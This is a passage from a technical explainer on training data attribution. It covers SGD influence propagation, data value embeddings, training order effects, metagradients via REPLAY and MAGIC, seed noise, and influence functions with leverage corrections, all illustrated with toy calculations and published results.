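When the curvature is positive and the learning rate moderate, training pulls both runs towards the same minimum, and the early difference disappears. Negative curvature pushes the runs apart, like two balls starting on either side of a ridge. The last row shows the edge-of-stability threshold from the previous section, where a difference along the sharpest direction flips sign at each step without shrinking. Its effect on the target therefore depends on whether training stops after an odd or an even number of steps.

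A model with many parameters has a different curvature in each direction, so the effect of a single update can fade quickly in one direction and hardly at all in another, which can reverse the sign of the net effect. Suppose that dropping an example raises a linear target, where lower is better, by 3 through a sharply curved direction with ηh = 0.1, and lowers it by 1 through a nearly flat direction with ηh = 0.001. Right after the step the net effect is +2, so the example looks helpful. After 50 more steps the sharp direction contributes about 0.02 and the flat one −0.95, for a net effect of −0.94. Adding up immediate effects would miss that the example is harmful by then. This reversal happens even though every step is exactly linear and no curvature is negative.

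Hara and colleagues found a practical sign that early effects fade. When they used the estimates to choose training images to delete, retracing only the last of the 20 epochs worked about as well as retracing all of them. But their main retraining test ran normal SGD for 19 epochs and left out the chosen images only in the last one, so it gives little evidence about how much the images' earlier occurrences mattered.

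### Data value embedding

The backward sweep has to start again for every new target, because it begins with that target's gradient. Wang and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that one pass serves all targets. They take everything in the SGD-influence formula except u_T and call it the example's data value embedding:

e_s(z) = η_s (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(z; θ_s),

with the factor 1/|B| absorbed into η. This vector is the gap that dropping z would leave in the final parameters. The estimated effect on any target is then a dot product with u_T.

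To compute the embeddings cheaply, they replace each minibatch Hessian with the sum of ggᵀ over the examples in the minibatch, where g is an example's gradient. This is a common approximation for models with a cross-entropy loss, such as language models. Multiplying out the product then gives a recursion:

e_s(z) = η_s g − η_s Σ (g″ · g) e(z″),

where the sum runs over every example z″ in every later minibatch, and g″ is the gradient of z″ at the step that used it. The last step's embeddings are just ηg. Each earlier embedding needs only the later ones, so the computation goes backwards through the run, keeping the sum in a single running matrix.

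In the recursion, each later example subtracts from an early example's embedding in proportion to the similarity of their gradients, which weakens the early example's effect. Wang and colleagues give the case of an early document about quantum computing, which hardly matters to the final model if many more such documents follow but keeps most of its influence if few do. They distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned because the new data are different.

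To save space, the method randomly projects each gradient onto a much shorter vector and treats the network's layers as independent. Wang and colleagues timed the method on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, after training the model on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. The method computed embeddings from the stored gradients for about 668 examples per second. LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions, processed about 42 per second and needed a similar amount of disk space, 170 GB.

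Tan and colleagues report that the random projection noticeably reduces accuracy. The approximation to the Hessian also has no negative eigenvalues, so it can't represent the growth that negative curvature causes. Wang and colleagues tested their estimates on a small digit classifier trained with plain SGD. The estimates had a high rank correlation with the effects of actual removals, while the influence function's correlation was very weak. For larger models they use SGD as a stand-in for Adam, which can make the estimates much less accurate. When Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW, the SGD formula's estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.48 with the true effects of single-occurrence removal, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 for a version that follows AdamW's own updates.

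The method divides the Pythia training run into three phases. Wang and colleagues averaged the estimated effects on the final validation loss for each minibatch and divided by the learning rate to make stages comparable.

- In a brief warm-up phase at the start, the estimated influence is very high. Gradients are large there and shrink quickly afterwards, so the later steps erase only part of what the early ones did.
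- A long stretch of low influence follows, from early to middle training. Gradients are now fairly steady, and many later minibatches with similar content wear away each example's effect.
- From then on influence climbs gradually, because later examples have fewer steps after them.

The final climb almost follows from the formula. If nearly every step shrinks the gap, examples with fewer steps after them keep more of their effect. The high values at the start are more informative because those examples kept their influence despite having the most steps after them.

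A separate experiment gives the pattern some support. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on minibatches selected so that their gradients aligned with those of validation text. Selecting them this way only in the first 2,000 iterations and after iteration 20,000 gave almost the same performance as doing so throughout. Doing so only in the first 2,000 iterations, less than 4% of training, gave about half of the improvement. Data in the middle of training may matter less to the final model, or gradient alignment may be a worse guide to good data in that stretch.

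### The order of two examples

Propagation also explains why the order of the training data matters. Start from parameters θ and take one step on A and one on B, both with learning rate η. Let g_A, g_B, H_A and H_B be the two examples' gradients and Hessians at θ. After the step on A, the gradient of B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. The two orders therefore end at

A then B: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A
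B then A: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

and the difference between them, up to terms of order η³, is

η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The formula is exact for quadratic losses. In the toy model, starting from 0 with η = 0.5, training on A then B ends at 4, and training on B then A ends at 5. The difference is 4 − 5 = −1, which matches the formula's 0.25 × (−8 + 4) = −1. The later example counts for more because the final θ is half its value plus a quarter of the earlier example's value. The order makes no difference when H_B g_A and H_A g_B are equal, as they are for two copies of the same example.

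When the learning rate η is small, swapping two neighbouring updates barely changes the final parameters. The terms of order η are the same either way, so the difference is only of order η². But these differences can add up, so moving an update past about 1/η others can change the parameters by an amount of order η, which is as large as the update itself. In the scalar case with ηh = 0.1, an update keeps 0.5% of its effect if 50 steps follow it and all of its effect if it comes last.

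TracIn captures some of this because it evaluates each gradient at the parameters the run had reached. But Schioppa and colleagues point out that once the terms are computed, their sum is the same in any order. The sum does not discount an update for the steps that came after it.

### Repeated examples

Most image classifiers are trained on each example many times. Hara and colleagues estimate the effect of removing an example from all epochs by applying their formula to each occurrence and adding the results. Wang and colleagues do the same with embeddings. In *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that adding the results treats the effects from different epochs as independent.

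In the toy run, dropping the first occurrence of A lowers the final θ by 0.5 and dropping the second lowers it by 1, so the sum predicts a fall of 1.5. Retraining without A lowers θ by 2. The sum is too small because the estimate for the first occurrence includes the later step on A, which halves the early gap in θ. Retraining without A removes that step too, so more of the gap remains.

In general, when the replay reaches a step t that should have used z again, the gap becomes

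δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ + (ηₜ/|Bₜ|) [∇ℓ(z; θₜ) + H_z δₜ],

where H_z is the Hessian of z's own loss. The sum over occurrences includes everything except the last term, H_zδₜ. In the toy run, putting this term back gives the correct fall of 2.

The sum is still the exact derivative of the final parameters with respect to z's data weight. The missing term is proportional to a gap that the removal created, so it is second order in the change to the weight, and omitting it is a linearization error. This error explains part of the difference in the earlier table between the estimated effect of removing A, 4.5, and the true effect, 8. With the correct gap of −2, the estimate would be 6. The remaining 2 comes from the target's own curvature.

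The missing term is smaller in larger minibatches, but it accumulates over training. Hara and colleagues used a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.05 for their image classifiers. With these values, if the example's own loss has a curvature of 10 along the gap, each further occurrence shrinks the estimated gap by an extra 0.8%. Over the 19 epochs after the first occurrence, this makes the estimated effect of that occurrence about 14% too small.

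Repeating a text during training can also make up for the fading of its influence. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikipedia articles and used as their target a passage from the training set about a military video game. After the first epoch, a passage about the history of a war had the most influence on the target's loss, although one would expect the target itself to rank first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the target having come up during the low-influence stretch. After the second and third epochs, the target ranked first.

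In a very long run, the timing of individual occurrences stops mattering. Suppose that an example pushes the parameter by ηg at every step and that the curvature is constant, with ηh between 0 and 2. The surviving parts of all the pushes form a geometric series,

ηg [1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …] = g/h,

and the learning rate cancels. A gradient divided by a curvature is the one-parameter form of the classical influence function. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves a general version: under certain assumptions, if training converges to a local minimum, the propagated response converges to the influence function. Language models that see their data once and stop well short of a minimum are far from this limit.

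### Changes over the course of training

Schioppa and colleagues tested how long influence scores stay accurate in real networks. They took a partly trained checkpoint and continued training twice with the same minibatches and random seeds, once unchanged and once with the weight of a single training example lowered by 0.01. At each step they measured the difference between the two runs' losses on 16 test examples. They repeated this for 32 training examples and correlated the differences with influence scores computed at the starting checkpoint.

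For BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and hovered around zero. For a ResNet image classifier, it was never high and declined steadily. The paper calls this loss of accuracy in the scores the "fading of influence", although the effect on the model itself increased. When the researchers gave extra weight to 16 training examples, the distance between the parameters trained with and without that weight grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates.

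This growth doesn't necessarily make a first-order estimate inaccurate, because the propagation product can also grow exponentially. The scores in the experiment left that product out. But in a linear system, a larger change in weight would start the runs further apart without changing how fast they separate. In the BERT experiments, the fitted rate depended on the size of the change and varied between 30 and 130, which suggests that linearization error was growing along with the gap. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict only a limited number of further training steps.

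*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines how influence changes while a model learns. In its toy example, a two-layer linear network learns the features of plants and animals. It learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. While the network is learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helps it with "sparrow", because the two share the features of animals. Once it starts to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes it worse at "sparrow", and this harm peaks as the two groups split.

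Lee and colleagues checked this by retraining without "dog" and comparing the losses on the other items throughout training. The differences followed a similar pattern, including the changes of sign. In another test, leaving an item out only during a short window had the largest effect when the window covered the predicted peak.

Their main measure is a Bayesian influence function. It samples parameter settings near a checkpoint, favouring those with a low training loss, and computes the covariance between the losses of two examples. A positive covariance means that giving more weight to one example should lower the loss on the other. The theory behind it predicts reversals when a model moves between two kinds of solution. If a share π of the samples belongs to the new kind, the covariance is

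average covariance within each kind + π(1 − π) ΔᵢΔⱼ,

where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in the two examples' average losses between the new kind and the old. The second term is largest at π = 0.5. Suppose that the covariance within each kind is 0.1, and that the new solution lowers the loss on one example by 1 and raises the loss on the other by 2. Halfway through the transition the total is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so each example is temporarily harmful to the other. When 99% of the samples are of the new kind, the total is back to 0.08.

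Lee and colleagues also applied the measure to individual tokens in Pythia language models. Opening and closing brackets and similar delimiters had a helpful influence on each other very early in training, which became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart. Models learn to continue patterns from earlier in the same text using a mechanism called an induction circuit. Tokens that repeat such patterns began to influence each other more strongly after about 128 training steps, and this influence peaked at around 30,000 steps, which matches earlier findings on when the circuit develops. In a small language model that the researchers trained from scratch, giving these patterns more weight just as the circuit began to form sped up its formation significantly more than doing so earlier.

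The Pythia measurements describe how sensitive the model is at each checkpoint, not how an example from that stage affects the finished model. An example could be helpful when the model trains on it and still have no effect at the end if later steps erase the difference. Estimating the final effect requires applying the propagation product to the sensitivity.

Sign changes also make TracIn scores harder to interpret. As Lee and colleagues point out, contributions from different stages of training can cancel in the sum. An example that lowered the target by 5 early in training and raised it by 5 later gets a score of zero, the same as an example that never affected the target.

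## Differentiating through a whole training run

For plain SGD, the propagation product gives the exact derivative of the final target with respect to a data weight, but methods that use it at scale approximate it, and it doesn't cover Adam. A more general approach is to differentiate the whole training run as one long computation. Automatic differentiation, which software uses to compute the gradient of a loss, splits a computation into simple operations and combines their derivatives with the chain rule. Applying it to an entire run gives a metagradient, the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training. When that choice is the list of data weights, the metagradient is the vector ∇f(1) in the first-order estimate.

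### The backward recursion

Adam's next step depends on its running averages m and v as well as on the parameters, so differentiating the parameters alone would miss part of an example's effect. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, therefore differentiate the optimizer state sₜ, which contains everything that carries over from one step to the next. For SGD the state is just θₜ, and for Adam it is θₜ, mₜ and vₜ. Ilyas and Engstrom apply the technique to data weights in their attribution method, MAGIC. Each training step computes the weighted gradient of its minibatch and feeds it to the optimizer's update rule hₜ:

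gₜ = Σ wᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ), with the sum over the examples i in Bₜ
sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, gₜ)

Let Δₜ be the derivative of the final target with respect to sₜ. It gives the rate at which the target would change if someone nudged the state at step t and let the rest of the run proceed. Like Hara and colleagues' backward sweep, the algorithm works from the end of the run to the start:

1. Set Δ_T to the gradient of the target at the final parameters. For Adam, the entries for m and v are zero, because the target does not depend on them directly.
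2. Go to the last step t and differentiate the product hₜ · Δₜ₊₁ with respect to the data weights, treating Δₜ₊₁ as a constant. The result is each example's contribution through that step.
3. Differentiate the same product with respect to sₜ. The result is Δₜ.
4. Repeat for the step before, down to the first, and add up each example's contributions.

In the toy run from the first section, the update is θ − 0.5w(θ − a), so every step halves Δ.

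| Step | Example | θ before the step | Δ after the step | Change in θ per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | 6 | −3 | −1 | +3 |
| 3 | A | 4 | −1.5 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | B | 4 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 0 | −0.375 | 4 | −1.5 |

The metagradient is −4.5 for A and +3 for B, so the predicted changes from removing them are +4.5 and −3, the same as in the earlier table.

For Adam, Δ has three parts. Take a single parameter and ignore weight decay and the rescaling at the start of training. Write a, b and c for the derivatives of the target with respect to θ, m and v after the step, and D = √(v + ε_root) + ε for the denominator of the update. Then, with m and v at their updated values,

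b′ = b − ηa / D
c′ = c + ηam / (2D² √(v + ε_root))
q = (1 − β₁)b′ + 2(1 − β₂)g c′.

Here q is the derivative of the target with respect to the minibatch gradient g, so example i contributes q · ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ). The three parts of Δ before the step are a + Hq, β₁b′ and β₂c′, where H is the Hessian of the minibatch loss. With many parameters, the same formulas hold entry by entry, except that H is a matrix. For SGD, q is −ηa, and a + Hq becomes (I − ηH)a.

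The terms b′ and c′ track how a changed gradient alters m and v, which then alter later updates even if the parameters have barely moved. Plain SGD has no such effect. With β₁ = 0.95 and β₂ = 0.975, which Ilyas and Engstrom used for their language models, m still contains 36% of a change after 20 steps, and v contains 60%.

Engstrom and colleagues add a constant, ε_root, under the square root in Adam's update. The slope of a square root grows without limit near zero, so without the constant, a parameter with a tiny v can make the metagradient extremely large. Standard Adam does not include ε_root, so the derivative is exact, up to rounding, for a slightly modified optimizer. The training setup must also be metasmooth, meaning that the derivative changes little when the setup changes slightly.

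*Distributional Training Data Attribution* also gives a recursion for differentiating a run forwards, which updates the derivative of the parameters with respect to the weight on one training example as training proceeds. It needs no stored states, and its result applies to every target, but each pass through the run covers only one example. With 50,000 training images and a single target, the forward method needs 50,000 passes and the backward method needs one.

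### Storing a few states and recomputing the rest

The backward recursion needs the states in the reverse of the order training produces them. Automatic differentiation normally stores the intermediate result of every operation, which would take terabytes for a whole run, even for a small digit classifier. Differentiating one step at a time reduces this to one stored state per step, but that is still a lot for a large model. With a billion trainable parameters, an Adam state contains three billion numbers, or 12 GB at 32-bit precision, so 1,024 states would take about 12 TB.

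Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves only some of the states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training. Suppose a run has eight states, s₀ to s₇. REPLAY trains from s₀ and saves s₄, s₆ and s₇. It processes s₇ and s₆, deletes them, and retrains one step from s₄ to recover s₅. After processing s₅ and s₄, it returns to s₀ and repeats the procedure on the first half of the run. This takes 12 training steps instead of 7, but REPLAY stores at most four states at a time.

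In general, REPLAY splits the run into k segments, saves the start of each, and splits each segment again when the backward pass reaches it. For T steps it stores at most about k·log_k(T) states and goes through training at most 1 + log_k(T) times. The choice of k trades storage against computation, as these bounds for a run with 1,024 states show:

| Method | States stored at once | Passes through training | Storage for a billion parameters |
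|---|---|---|---|
| Store every state | 1,024 | 1 | 12.3 TB |
| REPLAY, k = 32 | 64 | 3 | 0.77 TB |
| REPLAY, k = 4 | 20 | 6 | 0.24 TB |

The reruns must reproduce the original states, so they need the same data order, random image distortions and other random choices. Earlier researchers tried to avoid storage altogether by running the optimizer in reverse. Engstrom and colleagues point out that plain SGD steps generally have no inverse, and that rounding errors cause problems even for optimizers that are reversible in theory.

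Recomputing states is only part of the computation. Each backward step also differentiates a calculation that already contains a gradient, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues' implementation needs higher numerical precision than language-model training often uses, and it can't use the specialized software that speeds up normal training. In practice, computing a metagradient for one target takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model.

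### How well the exact derivative predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC in three settings. In each, they removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed and data order, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones.

| Model | Training data | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 12 epochs | Loss on 50 test images |
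| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,608 Wikitext passages, 4 epochs | Loss on held-out passages |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions | About 270,000 instructions with answers | Loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test |

Gemma-2B has about two billion parameters, but the fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes them and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's average rank correlation (LDS) was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method tested. On Gemma-2B it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. It was also close to 1 on GPT-2. MAGIC's predictions were the right size without rescaling.

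Some of this advantage may come from what the test measures. As Ilyas and Engstrom explain, earlier methods predict how a training procedure behaves on average over random seeds, so they miss whatever is specific to the run under study.

MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of training data removed rose to 20%. This decline can be attributed to linearization error, caused by curvature in the data weights, because the test rules out the other explanations. The derivative covers every later step and the optimizer that the run used, and retraining with the same seed and data order adds no random variation. Rounding errors in the derivative can't explain the decline either, because the same scores are used for every removal fraction, so any error in them would already lower the correlation when 1% of the data was removed.

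The next term of the Taylor expansion shows why it grows. Let d be a list with a 1 for each removed example and a 0 for the rest, and let K be the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the data weights. Then

f(1 − d) ≈ f(1) − ∇f(1) · d + ½ dᵀKd.

To this order, removing a random fraction p of the data changes the slope for example i by, on average, −p times the sum of row i of K. That shift is twenty times larger when 20% of the data is removed than when 1% is, so the original slopes become less useful for ranking subsets. The last term also has the same average for all random subsets of a given size. This average makes the predicted losses wrong but doesn't change their order, so the rank correlation doesn't measure the full effect of the curvature.

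Ilyas and Engstrom describe their method as in some sense optimal among linear predictors. This applies to small removals. When 20% of the training data is removed, a linear predictor with different slopes could fit the outcomes better than one that uses the exact derivative at the full dataset.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured the exact method again, using 300 retrained models for each removal fraction.

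| Setting | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, ten seeds | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, four runs | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The image classifier has noticeable curvature even at 5%, while the language model has almost none that affects the ranking. The language model started from a pretrained checkpoint and took only 256 small steps, whereas the classifier trained from scratch for 2,000 steps. That could explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different optimizers, architectures and data.

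### Many targets at once

On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom needed about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU to score all 50,000 training images for one test image. Each additional test image takes another 15 minutes, so 500 would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. TRAK and EK-FAC need much more compute for a single target, but the amount hardly grows with the number of targets.

Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of targets, such as the average loss on a test set. Chen and colleagues use this to estimate the scores for many separate targets. They arrange the scores in a matrix with a row for each target and a column for each training example. Each run of REPLAY computes one weighted combination of the rows, and the method approximates each row by the closest vector it can build from these combinations. For example, if two test images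 respond to the training data in almost the same way, a single run on their sum is nearly enough to estimate both rows.

To find the closest vector, the method needs the dot product of each new measurement with every unknown row. It gets these from a forward pass that computes how the final parameters would change if the data weights moved in the direction of the measurement. Multiplying that change by each target's gradient gives all the dot products. Chen and colleagues claim "no extra cost", but every replay comes with a forward pass through training that MAGIC doesn't need.

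They propose two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE aims to reconstruct the matrix as a whole, and SPELL gives every target equal importance, as LDS does. The LDS values for 500 targets with 1% of the data removed were:

| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10 | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact metagradients for 50 targets, used to approximate the rest | 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
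| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL is the best of the options that need less compute, but it uses a fifth as many replays and loses about half of the accuracy. The derivative in these estimates is also approximate, which adds a new source of error.

MAGE is much more accurate for some targets than for others. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 targets, row lengths span more than eight orders of magnitude, and the longest quarter of the rows contains 99.2% of the matrix's total squared length. MAGE concentrates on those rows. With 500 replays, its LDS was 0.92 for the longest quarter and 0.35 for the shortest, while SPELL scored 0.76 and 0.59. MAGIC scored 0.92 and 0.88, so influence on the shortest rows is small but still predictable. Ranking the rows by length gives almost the same order as ranking the targets by the size of their loss gradients,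 which are available right after training, so a user can tell in advance which targets MAGE is likely to handle well.

### This model or the average model

The metagradient describes one run, with its particular starting parameters and data order. With a new seed, an example's effect can change.

In the toy run, the order can change whether B is harmful or helpful. In the order A, B, A, B, removing B lowers the target by 2.5, so B is harmful. In the order B, A, B, A, the run ends at θ = 6.25 with a target of 1.53. Without B it ends at 6 with a target of 2, so here B is slightly helpful. Averaged over the two orders, removing B lowers the target by about 1.02, which is not the effect in either run.

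If f(w) is the target after a run with random seed and data order, and f̂(w) is a prediction that does not depend on them, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + Var[f(w)].

Ilyas and Engstrom call the first part the reducible error, which is zero for a method that predicts the average outcome perfectly. The second part is the variation between runs, the same noise that lowers LDS values. If the target has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, even a perfect prediction of the average will typically miss a single run by about 0.05.

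Fixing the seed and the data order makes the second part zero. Ilyas and Engstrom argue for fixing them because people often want to know about a particular model. For example, someone investigating why a deployed chatbot gave a dangerous answer needs to explain that chatbot's behaviour, and how other models that the same procedure could have produced would behave may not matter.

The average is more useful for decisions about future training. A developer who removes data and retrains will usually get a new data order, and an effect that depended on the old order may not recur. The fixed-order comparison is also somewhat artificial because it leaves a gap in each minibatch where the removed example used to be. An ordinary training program would shuffle the remaining data and fill the gap.

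Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) point out in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that even for a given trained model, there is no unique model that would have resulted without the example, because the result depends on how the retraining goes. Replaying the recorded run is a testable way to choose one, though other choices are also reasonable.

Averaging the metagradients from several seeds predicts the average change across runs, but a prediction of the average can't be turned into predictions for single runs. For B in the toy example, the metagradient predicts a change of −3 under the first ordering and 0 under the second. Their average, −1.5, is a fair estimate of the true average of −1.02. Using ten seeds takes ten times as much compute per target.

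### When seed noise hides the effect

Nguyen and colleagues measured how large single-example effects are compared with the variation between runs. They used tiny datasets, 150 images of three handwritten digits and 500 images from CIFAR-10, so that they could retrain without each example in turn. For each example, they trained ten models with it and ten without it, and took the last five checkpoints of each. They tested whether the average effect on each test image differed from zero. The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if the example had no effect, so a high p-value means that noise could easily explain the result.

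| Dataset | Mean p-value, starting parameters vary | Mean p-value, only batch order varies |
|---|---|---|
| Three digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Only the digit classifier with fixed starting parameters had a mean p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the starting parameters were the larger source of noise. Noise also increased with model complexity. When only the batch order varied, the mean p-value on the digits rose from 0.025 for a network with two convolutional layers to 0.370 for one with three, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network.

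The value of 0.692 is strange, because a well-calibrated test should give an average of 0.5 for examples with no effect. This may be because the test measures noise by comparing every model trained with the example to every model trained without it, including pairs with different starting parameters. Two runs with the same starting parameters are probably much more alike. If so, the test overstates the noise in matched comparisons like MAGIC's, though it is still relevant to a developer who will retrain from a new seed.

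A few pairs of training and test images had consistent effects across runs, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. Consistent estimated scores are not enough to identify them, because an estimator's scores can be consistent when the true effects are not. On the digits, a method that scores examples by the angle between their gradients had a mean p-value of 0.003, while the true effects had 0.331. In the setting where Nguyen and colleagues report the comparison in detail, no estimator's scores, averaged over runs, correlated with the average true effects.

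*Distributional Training Data Attribution* is more optimistic, calling leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so a comparison based on a few runs will show a low correlation even if the method is right. The paper reports that common methods approximate the distribution of retrained models well. This is compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' result, because the distributions with and without the example are so similar that a method predicting no change would also come close.

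The noise is less of a problem for groups of examples. Suppose again that the standard deviation between seeds is 0.05 and that removing one example changes the target by 0.001. For the effect to be twice its standard error, we would need about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. If removing a hundred such examples together changes the target by 0.1, two runs of each kind are enough. Vary and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 showed that seed variation can still be large at that scale.

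## Influence functions computed from the final model

An influence function can be computed from just the finished model and the training data, even if nobody saved the intermediate states or the data order. Unlike a metagradient, it doesn't require replaying the whole training run, because it assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method from robust statistics into machine learning.

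### From a minimum to the inverse Hessian

Let the training loss be the weighted sum of the examples' losses. At a minimum, its gradient is zero:

Σ wⱼ ∇ℓ(zⱼ; θ) = 0.

If the weight w of one example z changes slightly, the minimum moves to wherever the gradients cancel again. Differentiating the equation with respect to w gives

g + H · dθ/dw = 0, and so dθ/dw = −H⁻¹g.

Here g is the gradient of z's loss and H is the Hessian of the whole training loss, both at the minimum. Removing z lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted change in the parameters is H⁻¹g. The predicted change in the target is u·H⁻¹g, where u is the target's gradient. Papers that average the training loss over N examples instead of summing it have an extra factor of 1/N. With one parameter, H⁻¹g is the gradient divided by the curvature, so the same gradient moves the minimum further when the loss is flatter.

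The derivation and its use for removal rely on five assumptions:

- The losses are smooth enough to have second derivatives.
- Training has reached a minimum. Otherwise the gradients don't cancel, and the first equation is false.
- The curvature is positive in every direction, so H has an inverse. Along a flat direction, the equation doesn't determine how far the parameters move.
- Retraining without z leads to the same minimum that the original one turns into as z's weight falls. A strongly convex loss guarantees this because it has only one minimum. A neural network can have many.
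- The derivative dθ/dw stays the same as the weight goes from 1 to 0, and the target is linear in θ over that distance. Only the failure of this last assumption causes linearization error.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies the first four. When Koh and Liang left out one training example at a time and retrained such a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes.

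### An endless run near the minimum

The previous sections showed that with one parameter, the surviving parts of endlessly repeated pushes add up to g/h. The same series holds for matrices. If η is below 2 divided by the largest curvature,

H⁻¹g = ηg + (I − ηH)ηg + (I − ηH)²ηg + …

Suppose training continues from the minimum with full-batch gradient descent but without z. Each step omits z's gradient, which adds ηg to the gap between the runs with and without z, and each later step multiplies that contribution by I − ηH. As the number of steps grows, the gap converges to H⁻¹g.

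The formula thus describes an imaginary run that starts from the final parameters and in which the curvature and the gradient for z stay constant. The real run affects the score only through its final parameters, so the score can't depend on when the run used z.

In a direction with curvature h, the first n steps produce a share 1 − (1 − ηh)ⁿ of the total movement. After 50 steps, this share is 99.5% if ηh = 0.1 but only 0.5% if ηh = 0.0001. In nearly flat directions, the formula therefore includes movement that would not have happened yet in a real run.

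The series also gives a practical way to compute H⁻¹g without building H. The LiSSA algorithm adds up the first terms of the series and estimates each product with H from randomly drawn examples. For the digit classifier, which had 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang got accurate estimates from 5,000 terms averaged over ten repeats, and a single repeat was enough to identify the most influential images. Because H is symmetric, u·H⁻¹g equals g·H⁻¹u, so H⁻¹u only has to be computed once to score all training examples for that target.

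### Leverage and the exact error in linear regression

In linear regression, the curvature does not depend on θ, and there is an exact formula for the linearization error. The model predicts a label y from features x as x·θ, with loss ½(y − x·θ)². Write r = y − x·θ for the residual, the part of the label that the model fails to fit. The example's gradient is then −rx, and H is the sum of xxᵀ over the training set. The example's leverage is

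h = xᵀH⁻¹x.

An example's leverage, h, is how much the model's prediction for that example rises when we raise its label by 1 and refit the model. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the training examples add up to the number of parameters. With 1,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.01 for a model with 10 parameters and 0.5 for a model with 500.

The influence function predicts that removing the example moves its prediction away from the label by hr. But removal also takes the example's own term out of the Hessian, which becomes H − xxᵀ. A standard matrix identity gives

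(H − xxᵀ)⁻¹x = H⁻¹x / (1 − h),

so the prediction really moves by hr/(1 − h). For a residual of 1:

| Leverage h | Influence function | True change | Truth ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |

The toy model from the first section is a regression with a single constant feature. Its examples, A with value 8 and B with value 4, each have a leverage of 0.5. The model settles at 6 when trained to its minimum. Without A, the minimum is at 4, but the influence function predicts 5.

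The factor 1/(1 − h) applies to the example's effect on every prediction, because the estimated parameter change has the right direction but is too small. Since the factor differs between examples, the estimates can also rank them incorrectly. Suppose one example has a leverage of 0.05 and a residual of 2.4, and another has a leverage of 0.5 and a residual of 0.2. The estimated effects on their own predictions are 0.12 and 0.10, but the true effects are 0.126 and 0.20.

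Lowering the weight by ε moves the prediction by εhr/(1 − εh). With h = 0.5 and r = 1, a 10% reduction moves it by 0.0526, compared with a first-order estimate of 0.05.

When a model has enough parameters to fit every label exactly, an example can have a leverage of 1 and a residual of zero. Its influence is then zero, because lowering its weight changes nothing as long as the weight stays above zero. Once the weight is exactly zero, the model no longer has to fit that example's label, so retraining may produce a different prediction, and the whole effect of removal is linearization error.

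### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the estimate for each removed example by using the Hessian of the loss on the remaining examples. If H_z is the removed example's Hessian, the estimated parameter change is (H − H_z)⁻¹g instead of H⁻¹g. This is a Newton step, which moves the parameters to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss on the remaining examples.

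For linear regression, the correction supplies the missing factor of 1/(1 − h), so the estimate for a single example is exact. For logistic regression, the factor has the same form, with

h = p(1 − p) · xᵀH⁻¹x,

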